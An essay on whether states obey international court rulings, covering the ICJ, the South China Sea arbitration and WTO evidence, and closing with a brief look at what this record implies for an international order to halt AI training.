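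Congress could still have passed a law, but bills introduced in 2008 and 2011 failed. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, despite the ICJ's order to wait, and it has since executed at least five more of the men covered by the judgment. In Oklahoma, by contrast, the governor commuted Osbaldo Torres's death sentence in May 2004, partly because of the ICJ's ruling, and a Nevada court later held a hearing for another of the men.

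The outcome depended mostly on which U.S. state held the prisoner. The federal government wanted to comply, even though this did some political damage to President Bush, a former governor of Texas, but it could not force a reluctant state to go along. A foreign government negotiating with Washington could easily have assumed that Bush's memorandum settled the question.

### Leaving the court's reach

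A week after the memorandum, the Bush administration withdrew from the protocol that had let Mexico sue. The protocol gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights. The United States had proposed it in 1963 and had used it against Iran in the hostage case. So the administration was trying to carry out the judgment in Mexico's case while preventing further judgments against the United States under the protocol.

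The United States was repeating what it had done during the Nicaragua case. In October 1985, with a defeat on the merits likely, the *Department of State Letter and Statement concerning Termination of Acceptance* (1985) gave notice that the United States was ending its standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The United States also ended its 1956 friendship treaty with Nicaragua. Neither step removed the case from the Court, because jurisdiction depends on what a state has accepted when the other side sues.

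Other withdrawals followed the same pattern:

- France ended its declaration in January 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific.
- Britain narrowed its declaration in 2017 to exclude most claims about nuclear disarmament. It had just won a case that the Marshall Islands brought on that subject, but only on jurisdiction and by a single vote.
- The United States announced in October 2018 that it was ending a friendship treaty with Iran, on the same day that the ICJ ordered it to exempt humanitarian goods from sanctions. It also left a protocol on diplomatic relations after the Palestinians used it to challenge the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem.

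Withdrawing consent is legal, unlike ignoring a judgment, but it works slowly. After 1985, Germany, Mexico and Iran could still sue the United States under treaties it had not left.

Governments in general have become less willing to consent in advance to the ICJ's jurisdiction. According to figures from the legal scholar Eric Posner, quoted by Llamzon, states signed 9.7 treaties a year with a clause sending disputes to the ICJ between 1946 and 1965, 2.8 a year over the next two decades, and 1.3 a year from 1986 to 2004. The steepest fall came before the Nicaragua judgment, so shock at that judgment can't explain most of the decline. The share of states with a standing declaration fell from 60% in 1950 to 34% in the mid-2000s, and has since risen slightly to just under 39%.

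These withdrawals also distort compliance rates, because a major power that leaves after one defeat cannot be counted as refusing to obey a second ruling. The record since 1986 would probably look worse if France and the United States had kept their declarations.

### The South China Sea award

China claims most of the South China Sea, within a boundary on its maps that it calls the nine-dash line. In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs and rocks about 120 nautical miles from the Philippines. The Philippines began arbitration under UNCLOS in January 2013.

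China had opted out of compulsory procedures for disputes over sea boundaries and military activities, and UNCLOS tribunals can't decide who owns an island. *Small Nations and the Role of International Law* (Hioureas, 2026) describes how the Philippine legal team, which included Hioureas, worked around these limits. The team asked the tribunal to classify the disputed features, not to decide who owned them or where a boundary should run. Under UNCLOS, a proper island can have an exclusive economic zone of 200 nautical miles, a bare rock gets at most 12, and a reef that is under water at high tide gets nothing. It hardly mattered who owned the features if none of them had a large zone.

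China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and published a paper in December 2014 explaining why it thought the tribunal had no jurisdiction. UNCLOS allows arbitration to continue without one side, and the tribunal treated the paper as a formal objection. It also had to decide whether China's building of artificial islands was a military activity, which would have put it outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal held that it was not, because Chinese leaders had said repeatedly that the islands were for civilian purposes. But it refused to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese vessels had tried to cut off supplies to the Philippine marines who live on a rusting ship there, because that was clearly military.

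On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on almost everything else. China's foreign ministry issued a detailed rebuttal immediately, and Fortune (2016) took this as a sign that Chinese leaders had expected to lose. China called the award null and void and has never accepted any part of it.

| What the award held | China's conduct since | Match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
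| China has no historic rights to resources across the nine-dash line | It still claims historic rights and has pressed the Philippines not to drill for gas | No |
| Mischief Reef lies in the Philippine zone, and China's artificial island there is illegal | The military base is still there | No |
| Filipinos may fish at Scarborough Shoal | China let them return in October 2016, then increasingly drove them away | For a time |
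| Chinese ships must not endanger others | They have rammed Philippine vessels and used water cannon | No |
| China illegally damaged the reefs by building islands | It had mostly finished the islands by then and has started no large new ones on the disputed Spratly reefs in Philippine waters | Little left to test |

China's conduct at sea was worse in 2025 than in the years just after the award. In August a Chinese navy destroyer hit a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal. In September China declared part of the shoal a nature reserve, and in December Chinese water cannon injured three Filipino fishermen near Sabina Shoal. In 2026, ten years after the award, China still occupied Mischief Reef.

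### Did China adjust anyway?

Some observers think China has changed its behaviour without admitting it. It let the fishermen back within months of the ruling and has not built on Scarborough Shoal. In November 2024 it drew a formal line around the shoal and claimed the 12-mile territorial sea that a rock can have under the award. It has not drawn similar lines around the Spratly Islands as a group. *Can International Tribunals Maintain Impact in an Era of Great Power Competition?* also examines the July 2024 understanding between China and the Philippines on supplies for the marines at Second Thomas Shoal.

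All of these steps have other explanations that are at least as good. The fishermen returned after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, flew to Beijing and agreed to set the award aside. China therefore gave access as a favour to a friendly government, and later withdrew it. American warnings may have stopped China from building at Scarborough. The supply agreement followed a clash in June 2024 in which a Filipino sailor lost a thumb, and it concerned the one standoff that the arbitrators had refused to judge.

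Perry World House's *International Law and Conflict Disputes* argues instead that China has become the "de facto loser" because most governments consider its claims illegal. That is true of China's legal position. Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have used parts of the award's reasoning against China, and the United States endorsed its main conclusions in 2020. RANE's *A Look Back at a Landmark South China Sea Ruling* (2021) is more convincing about China's conduct. The risk-analysis firm found that China had hardened its position in the first five years after the award, and expected relative power to keep deciding who controlled the water.

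The award was still useful to the Philippines. The Diplomat's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration and the Limits of International Law* (2025) concludes that it did not resolve the dispute and asks what other options the Philippines has. Most of those options, such as closer military ties with the United States and Japan, are easier to defend with an award that establishes whose zone it is. But they rely on other countries' ships, which the tribunal had no power to provide.

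### Is it true that great powers always ignore adverse rulings?

The day before the South China Sea award, the political scientist Graham Allison predicted that China would reject it and argued that this was normal. The central claim of Allison (2016), *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict*, is that no permanent member of the Security Council has ever accepted an international court's ruling when, "in their view", it infringed their sovereignty or national security. Allison also makes the narrower claim that none had ever complied with a law of the sea ruling by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA).

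The prediction was right. The evidence for the general rule is thin, and some of it is wrong or has aged badly.

The narrower claim rested on two 2015 rulings, one against Russia and one against Britain, both less than a year and a half old when it was made. Russia later settled the Arctic Sunrise case and reportedly paid half the damages. Britain has since signed a treaty to give up the Chagos Islands, but the treaty isn't in force. A reply in Rappler points out that the PCA only provided administrative support in the South China Sea case, and that a separate tribunal under UNCLOS decided it.

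The United States vetoed two resolutions concerning the Nicaragua judgment, both in 1986. Allison writes that it vetoed six resolutions ordering it to comply, but the others that could make up this number came before the judgment. The United States also stayed bound by dozens of treaty clauses giving the Court jurisdiction, and it kept appearing when other states used them, although Allison writes that it then rejected the Court's jurisdiction in all future cases unless it made an explicit exception.

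A bigger problem is the phrase "in their view". One can always conclude that a government saw a serious threat to its sovereignty if it refused to obey a ruling, and that it saw none if it obeyed. To test the claim, somebody would have to judge the stakes before knowing how the government responded.

Several critics replied that Allison had made defiance look more normal than it is. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* argues that small countries can eventually prevail. The reply in Rappler mentions major powers that rejected a ruling and later complied. Inquirer's *Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?* proposes a fairer comparison, limited to nuclear-armed states that lost to militarily weak ones. That comparison suits the South China Sea dispute, but it leaves very few cases.

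### Losses that major powers accepted

In 1951 Britain lost a case against Norway over fishing. Norway had drawn its territorial waters from straight lines between its outermost islands, which closed large areas to British trawlers. Britain accepted the judgment and kept its trawlers out, although it had a far larger navy and had protected its boats there before. In 1964 it used similar lines off the west coast of Scotland. But Britain had brought the case, so compliance only required it to stop objecting. It also valued its NATO alliance with Norway much more than the fish.

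In 1953 France lost a dispute with Britain over the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets near Jersey, and accepted that they were British. This is a counterexample to the claim about sovereignty, though the islets had almost no inhabitants and no military use.

The Gulf of Maine case is the most useful comparison because the United States partly lost it while fighting Nicaragua in the same court. In October 1984 five ICJ judges divided the gulf between the United States and Canada. The United States had claimed all of Georges Bank, one of the richest fishing grounds in the Atlantic, but the judges gave Canada about a sixth of it, including some of the best scallop beds. New England's fishing industry was angry, but the US government accepted the line immediately, and both countries still enforce it. The American statement drafted two months later praised the case as a proper use of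 the Court.

The two cases differed in much more than the stakes:

| | Gulf of Maine | Nicaragua |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who went to court | Both states, by agreement | Nicaragua alone |
| Who chose the judges | The two states had a large say | Nicaragua named one extra judge; the rest were the Court's regular members |
| What the United States stood to lose | Part of a fishing ground | A covert war against a Soviet ally |
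| Relations with the other side | Close ally and trading partner | Enemy |
| Subjects left out | Ownership of Machias Seal Island | None that Washington wanted out |

Any of these differences could explain why the United States obeyed one judgment and not the other, so the two cases can't prove that the stakes were decisive. But they do contradict the theory that great powers simply ignore courts, because the same administration accepted one loss and rejected another at the same court in the same year.

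France's nuclear testing is the closest thing to a counterexample on security. In 1973 the ICJ ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France did not appear in court, and it tested in the atmosphere that summer and the next. In June 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, and the judges then closed the case by holding that this public promise was legally binding. France kept the promise, but it had been preparing to test underground for years, and it kept its nuclear weapons. The lawsuits and protests probably sped up the move, but they didn't make France give up anything it needed.

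A weaker version of Allison's claim therefore survives. Permanent members do accept rulings that require them to give up money, fish or minor territory, but there is no good example of one giving up an important military advantage because a court ordered it to. This version rests on only a few cases, mainly Nicaragua, the South China Sea and the interim order against Russia in Ukraine. It may not apply only to major powers, since Iceland, Colombia and Kenya also rejected rulings on matters they considered vital. But a major power also has a veto in the Security Council and an economy that few other states can punish without serious harm to their own.

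### Six ways to respond

| Response | Examples | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to appear | France (1973), the United States (1985), Russia (2013), China (2013) | The cases went ahead, and judges heard less of the state's side |
| Reject the ruling | The United States after Nicaragua and the steel rulings, Russia over Ukraine, China in 2016 | The conduct continued |
| Veto enforcement | The United States (1986, twice) | The Security Council did nothing |
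| Withdraw consent | France (1974), the United States (1985, 2005, 2018), Britain (2017, in part) | Fewer future cases, with existing duties unchanged |
| Comply with little fuss | Britain (1951), France (1953), the United States over the Gulf of Maine | The dispute ended |
| Bargain later | The United States with Nicaragua (1991), Russia with the Netherlands (2019), Britain with Mauritius (2025) | The winner got less than the ruling gave it, or got it late |

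These responses often come in sequence. The United States used five of them against Nicaragua, all except compliance, starting by withdrawing consent before the case began. Staying away from the proceedings is usually a poor legal tactic, but it lets a government avoid appearing to accept the result.

Non-appearance has also spread. The Diplomat's *International Law Is Under Siege in the South China Sea* (2017) argues that Russia revived the American approach in 2013, when it stayed out of the Arctic Sunrise case, and that great powers had found they could ignore the law of the sea tribunals "with impunity". *International Law Adrift* likewise calls the trend worrying, because compulsory procedures bring fewer disputes to court if the strongest states won't use them. "Impunity" describes China's case better than Russia's, since Russia eventually paid something.

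Compliance studies handle bargaining worse than any other response, because their ratings depend so much on when researchers assess the case. Settlements usually favour the stronger side. Nicaragua gave up a claim for billions of dollars in return for promises of aid, and Britain's treaty would let it keep its base on Diego Garcia.

### Why do weaker states keep suing?

Despite this record, weaker states increasingly use international law to challenge more powerful ones in court, according to *Weapon of the Weak* (Goldenziel, Blochberger and Granholm, 2025). The paper compiles a dataset of all cases filed at the ICJ, the PCA, ITLOS and the WTO, and uses the ICJ cases to study who sues whom. It also concludes that most of the world's states have had some dealings with the Court. Garay and colleagues cite it for the finding that weaker states are slightly more likely to gain relief.

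That success rate may reflect how small governments pick their cases as much as how the judges treat them, because a government with little money for lawyers will probably sue a major power only when it has a strong case. Winning also doesn't guarantee that the other side will comply. Garay and colleagues expect these cases to make compliance worse, because the winners often have little leverage over the losers. If they are right, the Court's overall compliance rate could fall even if no government became less willing to obey.

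Before the award, Goldenziel expected it to have some effect on China, writing in a comment on Opinio Juris' *Why China Will Ignore the UNCLOS Tribunal Judgment* (2015) that China couldn't ignore international law because it wanted to rise and improve its trade relations. China's trade has grown a great deal since then, including with the Philippines, so ignoring the award does not seem to have hurt its trade much.

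Small states can still gain from a ruling that the loser ignores. A judgment turns their version of events into an official finding, which they can use to win allies and get better terms in a later settlement. Hioureas argues that the choice of court and legal question matters as much for small states as the merits do. The Philippine case supports this, because the tribunal would have had no jurisdiction over a direct claim to the islands. Nicaragua concluded from its own case that suing can be useful even when the loser does not comply. Pellet, who represented Nicaragua in that case and several later ones, describes going to the Court as part of its foreign policy. Although Nicaragua has had little success collecting on that first judgment, it has since sued Costa Rica, Honduras, Colombia and Germany and obtained further judgments.

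## Does legal bindingness itself raise compliance?

Binding force probably makes states somewhat more likely to obey, but nobody has isolated its effect. The best comparison comes from American trade complaints, where filing a case at the WTO made the other country about 28 percentage points more likely to change its policy than negotiation alone did. But a WTO complaint also brings publicity, deadlines and a threat of retaliation, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the legal duty to obey.

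The causal question is whether a government that judges found to be breaking the law would have acted differently if their ruling had been only a recommendation. Thailand, for example, withdrew its guards from Preah Vihear after a binding judgment, but we can't know what it would have done after an advisory opinion. Researchers therefore have to compare different disputes, which usually differ in much more than legal force.

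### How a court with no effect can look successful

The disputes that reach a court are not typical, because states can often refuse consent, settle early or decide not to sue. This selection effect can badly distort a compliance rate, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that one state is breaking the law in each of 200 disputes. In 100 of them, that state would lose little by stopping, and 90% of these offenders would stop even without a court. In the other 100, the offender would lose a lot, and only 10% would stop. Now add a court whose rulings don't affect what any state does. Both sides have to consent to a case, so the court hears 70 disputes from the first group and only 10 from the second.

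| | Cheap disputes | Costly disputes | Offenders who stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heard by the court | 70 | 10 | 63 + 1 = 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Never heard | 30 | 90 | 27 + 9 = 36 of 120 (30%) |
| All disputes | 100 | 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The court has a compliance rate of 80%, compared with 30% for the disputes it never heard, even though it had no effect on compliance. If it heard all 200 disputes, its rate would fall to 50% with the same judges and law.

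Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose a different court hears only the 100 costly disputes and raises compliance in them from 10% to 40%. It has changed what 30 states do, but its compliance rate is still half that of the useless court. A court that works well can end up with a low compliance rate because governments that expect they would lose and obey will settle the easy cases before judgment.

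### Do commitments change states or sort them?

The best-known version of the selection argument is about treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly keep their treaties, but argued that governments often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A good record with such treaties is weak evidence of what would happen if a treaty demanded a difficult change, since a government would then have more to gain by cheating.

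The same reasoning applies to rulings. Britain easily obeyed the law of the sea tribunal's order to consult Ireland about a nuclear fuel plant, but that is weak evidence of how it would have responded to an order to keep the plant closed.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the argument on a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Members that haven't accepted it can keep older restrictions under transitional rules. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved reasons for accepting, and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect. The countries that signed up were already willing and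 able to keep their payments free, and the IMF encouraged members to wait until they were ready.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract the countries most likely to comply and make them comply more. They objected that von Stein's model relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared countries that were similar before some of them signed, they again found a large effect on compliance.

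The disagreement is hard to resolve. Matching similar countries removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and von Stein was worried about the ones they can't. But a model that tries to correct for unmeasured differences relies on assumptions about them, and its results can change a lot when those assumptions change. The IMF dispute concerns a promise in a treaty, not a court's ruling, but it is one of the few cases in which researchers could compare members of the same organisation with and without a binding duty.

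### Why would a state obey a ruling it dislikes?

The main theories of compliance disagree about whether binding force should matter at all.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman's theory is based on reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. *Formation of Human Rights Treaties, A Response to Alex Geisinger* (Opinio Juris, 2008) uses "reputation" narrowly to mean a state's record of complying with its international commitments, which helps other governments believe its promises. A government breaks a promise when it defies a binding ruling but not when it ignores a recommendation, so binding force should raise compliance, especially by governments that need others to trust them in future deals. It should matter less to a country whose partners have to deal with it anyway.

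Reciprocity requires an injured state that can respond in kind. If two countries fish in each other's waters, either can punish a violation by closing its own waters to the other's boats. Reciprocity works badly for human rights, because a government can't sensibly punish another by mistreating its own citizens.

A binding ruling can also help the people inside a country who want to comply. Davis (2016), in *Deterring Disputes*, argues that a WTO case gives leaders political cover with regulators and lobby groups, just as a boundary judgment can with voters. How much this helps depends on domestic law. Harrison, in *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence*, argues that the ICJ's decisions have no direct effect in American domestic law, and the Supreme Court took a similar view when it let Texas ignore the Avena judgment. If this theory is right, binding force should matter most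 where national courts and agencies can apply a ruling themselves. Israel's wall fits that prediction, since the government moved part of it to comply with its own Supreme Court but not with the ICJ.

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that most states want to comply, and that when they fail, it is usually because the rules are unclear or they lack money, skills or time. On this "managerial" view, clear rulings and practical help matter more than legal force or punishment. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, says that supporters of this view consider formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant.

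The managerial view explains Cameroon and Nigeria's slow work on their land boundary quite well. It is a poor explanation for the WTO's long disputes, because the United States and the EU have excellent trade lawyers and Reich found that much of the delay was deliberate.

### Rulings that work without legal force

In 2004, Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams offered the most direct challenge to the importance of binding force, arguing that a ruling can change what states do just by changing what each side expects of the other.

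Suppose two states both want a small island but neither wants to fight over it. If both send troops, each loses 10. If only one does, it gains 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they share the island and gain 2 each. A state should stay away if it expects the other to send troops, because getting nothing is better than losing 10, but it should send troops if it expects the other to stay away, because 5 is better than 2. There are two stable results, each with only one state sending troops, and each state prefers to be the one that does.

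Now a court announces that the island belongs to State A. Both governments expect A to stand firm, so B stays away out of self-interest. Economists call such a shared expectation a focal point. An advisory opinion or a respected mediator could create one too. Binding force would help only if it strengthened the expectation.

The theory fits boundary disputes and others in which both sides want to avoid a clash, which may be why Mitchell and Hensel found such high compliance with boundary rulings. It explains much less when one side gains by breaking the law whatever the other does, as when a government persecutes a minority, because that side isn't trying to coordinate with anyone.

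Ginsburg and McAdams also coded compliance with ICJ judgments from 1947 to 2003. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo 2005) gives their figures.

| How the case reached the ICJ | Complied | Did not comply | Not coded | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both states agreed to bring it | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| Treaty clause | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| Standing declarations | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

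The focal point theory predicts the high figure in the top row, because states that agreed to go to court presumably wanted a ruling that would settle the matter. A gap this large between the top and bottom rows would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But more than half of the 92 cases were not coded for compliance. Paulson found no such pattern in 14 later judgments, where three of the five states that had agreed to go to court complied only in part.

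If the coding is right, compliance with these rulings ranged from 40% to 86% depending on how the case got to court. Legal force can't explain any of that difference, because all of the rulings were equally binding.

### Do states obey the tribunals they control?

Posner and Yoo used the same data to argue instead that states comply more with "dependent" tribunals, whose members the two sides choose for a single dispute, than with "independent" ones, which have permanent judges and compulsory jurisdiction.

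In most disputes there is a range of outcomes that both governments would accept to avoid further conflict. An arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to rule within that range. A judge with a fixed term has less reason to do so and may instead try to develop the law or follow a moral conviction. If the ruling falls outside the range, the loser will ignore it.

Posner and Yoo rated the independence of tribunals on a scale of zero to five and compared the ratings with usage and compliance. Traditional arbitration scored zero. A survey of arbitrations since 1794 found compliance in 206 of the 220 cases with information on compliance (94%), but if the 247 cases without it were all failures, the rate would be 44%. The ICJ scored four when it relied on standing declarations, and had the 40% compliance rate shown in the table.

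The EU's Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's Appellate Body contradicted the theory by scoring high on both measures. Posner and Yoo left out the two European courts because Europe is a political community that can support independent judges. They set the WTO aside because they thought it had done no better than the trade system it replaced.

Helfer and Slaughter (2005) replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* that this amounts to removing the evidence against the theory. They also listed 15 international courts that Posner and Yoo hadn't examined, nearly all permanent and with compulsory jurisdiction. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, one of Posner and Yoo's best examples of a dependent tribunal, could pay American winners from Iranian money already set aside in a foreign bank, so it would probably have had a good payment record whoever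 appointed the judges.

Helfer and Slaughter think private access matters more than Posner and Yoo allowed. When individuals and companies can sue, a tribunal gets a steady supply of cases and allies inside each country. In Posner and Yoo's sample, the only tribunals with both private access and a compliance record were the two European courts. That supports Helfer and Slaughter's criticism, but it also means the sample can't separate the effect of private access from the effect of being in Europe.

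The independence scores are doubtful too. In *Judicial Trilemma*, Dunoff and Pollack (2017) argue that a court can have at most two of three things: independent judges, judges who answer to states through reappointment, and published individual opinions. ICJ judges can seek re-election and their votes are public, so they may be less independent than a score of four suggests.

Helfer and Slaughter argued that states create independent courts to make their promises to each other more credible. When many states make a promise, each wants assurance that the rest will keep it, and an independent court is more likely to identify violations and declare them. States can still limit the judges through appointments, budgets and political pressure. As evidence, Helfer and Slaughter pointed out that states were creating more independent courts, accepting their jurisdiction more often and bringing more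 cases.

This shows that governments see some value in independent courts, but not that they obey them. Helfer and Slaughter have the better argument about method, and Posner and Yoo's stronger claim that independence reduces compliance has little remaining support. The debate is less useful for judging the effect of binding force, because arbitrators and permanent courts both issue binding rulings.

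### Comparing binding and non-binding decisions

A few comparisons come closer to the question. The table gives their results and the biggest problem with each.

| Comparison | Without binding force, or with less | With binding force | Biggest problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade panels before and after 1995, full compliance | 54% of 68 | 73% of 41 | The whole system changed at once |
| Inter-American Commission and Court of Human Rights, full compliance | 8% of 62 | About 5% | The Court gets the harder cases |
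| ICJ provisional measures before and after LaGrand | 1 of 13 | About half | Different cases and narrower orders |
| American trade complaints negotiated or filed at the WTO, any progress | 53% of 287 | 76% of 41 | Many filed cases never reach a ruling |

**Trade panels.** Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the system before the WTO, a losing government could stop a panel report from becoming binding by vetoing its adoption. Since 1995 it has not been able to do so alone. Full compliance rose from 54% under GATT to 73% under the WTO, but Posner and Yoo called the rise statistically insignificant, with a 14% probability of so large a difference arising by chance. Their test seems to have treated full, partial and no compliance as three separate results. Comparing full compliance with anything less lowers the probability to about 5%, so the improvement looks more likely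 to be real than they suggested.

But the 1995 reform also brought appeals, almost automatic permission to retaliate, and new rules on services and intellectual property. GATT members had authorised retaliation only once in nearly fifty years. The rise in compliance could therefore come from the threat of sanctions or from new cases that were easier to comply with. In disputes between the United States and the EU, compliance fell from ten of 16 rulings to two of six, though six is a small sample.

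Even though the system let losers block a ruling, 54% of them complied fully. They may have wanted to preserve the trading system, or feared that the winner would retaliate without permission, as the United States often threatened to do. Either way, they had strong reasons to comply that didn't depend on an inescapable legal duty.

**Human rights in the Americas.** The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights investigates complaints and makes recommendations. If a state doesn't respond well, the Commission can take the case to the Inter-American Court, whose judgments are binding. Posner and Yoo found full compliance with the Court in about 5% of its cases, and put the Commission's rate at 4%. Helfer and Slaughter corrected the Commission's figure to five of 62 cases (8%) and counted partial compliance in another 29.

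This is weak evidence that binding force adds nothing, because the Court mostly hears cases that the Commission failed to resolve, and one would expect less compliance in those cases. The two bodies may also use different standards for full compliance.

States' responses to different parts of the same judgment are more revealing. They routinely ignored the Court's orders to punish offenders or change their laws, but paid full compensation in about 28% of the cases where it was awarded. These duties are equally binding, but governments were more willing to pay compensation, which was politically easier.

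The ICJ's LaGrand judgment is a poor natural experiment, partly because the cases and the wording of the court's orders changed after it. The judgment also held that the orders had always been binding, so it removed doubt about their legal force rather than creating it.

Comparing final judgments with advisory opinions probably exaggerates the effect of binding force. The General Assembly often asks for an opinion because the state concerned won't consent to a lawsuit, as with Chagos and the wall. Those states were unlikely to obey a judgment either. But the British government worried about a binding ruling over Chagos, which suggests it took such rulings more seriously than advisory opinions.

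### Filing a case instead of negotiating

Davis's study deals with selection better than the others do because it starts with trade barriers that might have led to a case, not only those that did.

Every year the US Trade Representative publishes a report on foreign barriers to American exports. From the reports for 1995 to 2004, Davis collected 328 barriers in nine trading partners, including the EU, Japan, Canada and Mexico. The United States filed a WTO complaint about 41 of them and only negotiated over the other 287. Davis then checked whether later reports described progress, such as Canada's agreement to let in more American magazines. Davis did not count it as progress when Mexico lost a case over duties on American corn syrup and then taxed drinks that contained the syrup.

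The reports described progress on 31 of the 41 barriers taken to the WTO (76%) and 153 of the 287 others (53%). To make the groups more alike, Davis matched each WTO case with up to three negotiated barriers in the same country or group of countries, taking into account factors such as the industry's size, its political donations and how much the barrier distorted trade. In this sample of 160, a WTO complaint raised the probability of progress by 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 44.

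The gap was 22 points before matching, so adjusting for the differences made the effect larger. If the United States had filed only the easy cases, one would expect the adjustment to make the effect smaller. Davis argues that powerful industries push their governments to take hard cases to court.

There are still good reasons to doubt that the whole effect is real:

- Davis couldn't measure how strong each legal case was. Complainants win about 90% of WTO rulings, so governments clearly avoid weak cases. A barrier that obviously breaks the rules may be easier to remove by negotiation too.
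- The United States may have worked harder on the barriers it took to the WTO, in ways that donations and industry size don't capture.
- The outcomes come from the American trade office, which wants to look effective. This would bias the result only if it exaggerated its WTO successes more than its other ones.
- Progress means some improvement in the policy. It doesn't have to mean full compliance.

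Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of filing a complaint, and most complaints end before a panel rules. Some defendants settle because they expect a binding ruling, so legal force may matter even in cases that end without one. But filing a complaint also shows that the United States cares enough to pay for lawyers and risk a quarrel. It would send much the same signal if the process ended in non-binding recommendations.

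The effect might be larger for smaller countries, as Davis expects, because they have less power in ordinary negotiations. But Antigua's experience in the gambling dispute suggests the effect could be smaller for them.

Rulings can also influence countries they don't bind. Davis interviewed a senior Japanese agriculture official who had studied the cotton ruling against the United States because Japan was planning new farm payments. After a ruling against Canada's support for solar power, the share prices of solar companies fell in India, which had a similar policy. Joshua Bolten, a former lawyer for the American trade office, said officials couldn't tell Congress that a bill broke WTO rules, because opponents might quote them in a later case, so they "would say with a wink that a policy was vulnerable to challenge".

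None of these countries was bound by the ruling, but each could expect a binding one against itself if another member sued. Davis also found, in complaints filed from 1975 to 2012, that past disputes made new ones less likely under the WTO but not under GATT. This may reflect deterrence, but governments may also have already brought their best cases or lost faith in the system. Posner and Yoo treat heavy use of a tribunal as a sign of success, while Davis treats a fall in complaints as one. The same trend in usage can't support both views without other evidence.

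A survey experiment could better isolate the effect of legal force. Researchers could describe the same ruling to two groups of voters, tell only one group that it was binding, and ask both whether their government should obey. Comparing the answers would show whether calling a ruling binding changes voters' opinions, but not whether a government under real pressure would act on those opinions. Researchers can't run the same experiment on governments because nobody can randomly assign binding force to rulings against states.

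### What binding force costs

Even if binding force raises compliance, it can reduce the number of states that a court reaches. In 2005, only 21 of the 35 American states had accepted the Inter-American Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the United States and Canada were among those that had not. The Inter-American Commission, which issues recommendations, could examine all 35. If compliance rates did not vary between states, binding judgments would need a compliance rate two-thirds higher than recommendations to make up for the missing states. For example, recommendations that 40% of the 35 states followed would change the conduct of 14 states, slightly more than the 13 or so affected by judgments that 60% of the 21 followed.

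The real threshold is probably lower, because governments that refuse a court's jurisdiction may be the least likely to follow its advice. But this is a reason to look at how many states a system covers as well as how often they obey.

Judges may also ask for less when their decisions bind. Dyevre (2019), in *Uncertainty and international adjudication*, describes the dilemma of a court that doesn't know how a government will react. It must either risk open defiance by ruling against the government or give way and accept an unjust or undesirable result. Defiance of advice is less embarrassing for a court, so judges can be bolder in an advisory opinion. In its opinion on Israel's occupation, for example, the ICJ demanded far more than in any of its binding orders over Gaza. The same caution may explain why its provisional measures have been narrower since LaGrand.

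Finally, states can withdraw or narrow their consent to a court's jurisdiction, as France, Britain and the United States have all done with the ICJ after uncomfortable cases. This suggests that governments expect binding rulings to have consequences, since a government that could safely ignore one judgment would have little reason to avoid the next. But it also means that a court can lose jurisdiction over a powerful state by ruling against it. Advisory opinions don't carry that risk, because the state has no consent to withdraw.

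## What does the record imply for an international order to halt AI training?

An order to halt AI training would probably fail if it bound only one major power while its rivals kept training. It would have a better chance if the leading states had agreed to halt together and could check each other's compliance. These are inferences from other kinds of dispute, because no international court has ruled on AI training.

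An AI halt order would be an international decision requiring states to stop the training of specified AI systems. Developers train a model by processing huge amounts of data on specialised chips, often thousands of them for weeks or months. Most proposals would identify dangerous training runs by the number of calculations they use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

In practice, no international body can issue a binding order to halt AI training today. The Security Council could in theory call a training run a threat to peace and order a halt under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but the United States and China could each veto it. Neither country has a standing declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction. The only binding international treaty on AI, a 2024 Council of Europe convention, creates no duties specific to general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose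 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also describes the summit's declaration, which is mostly a call for investment in AI in poorer countries.

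Two weeks earlier, nine states and nine companies had signed the Paris Call, including France, Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the United States or China. Its text, published in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". But it sets no common risk limits, so each company decides when to use those mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak to be effective.

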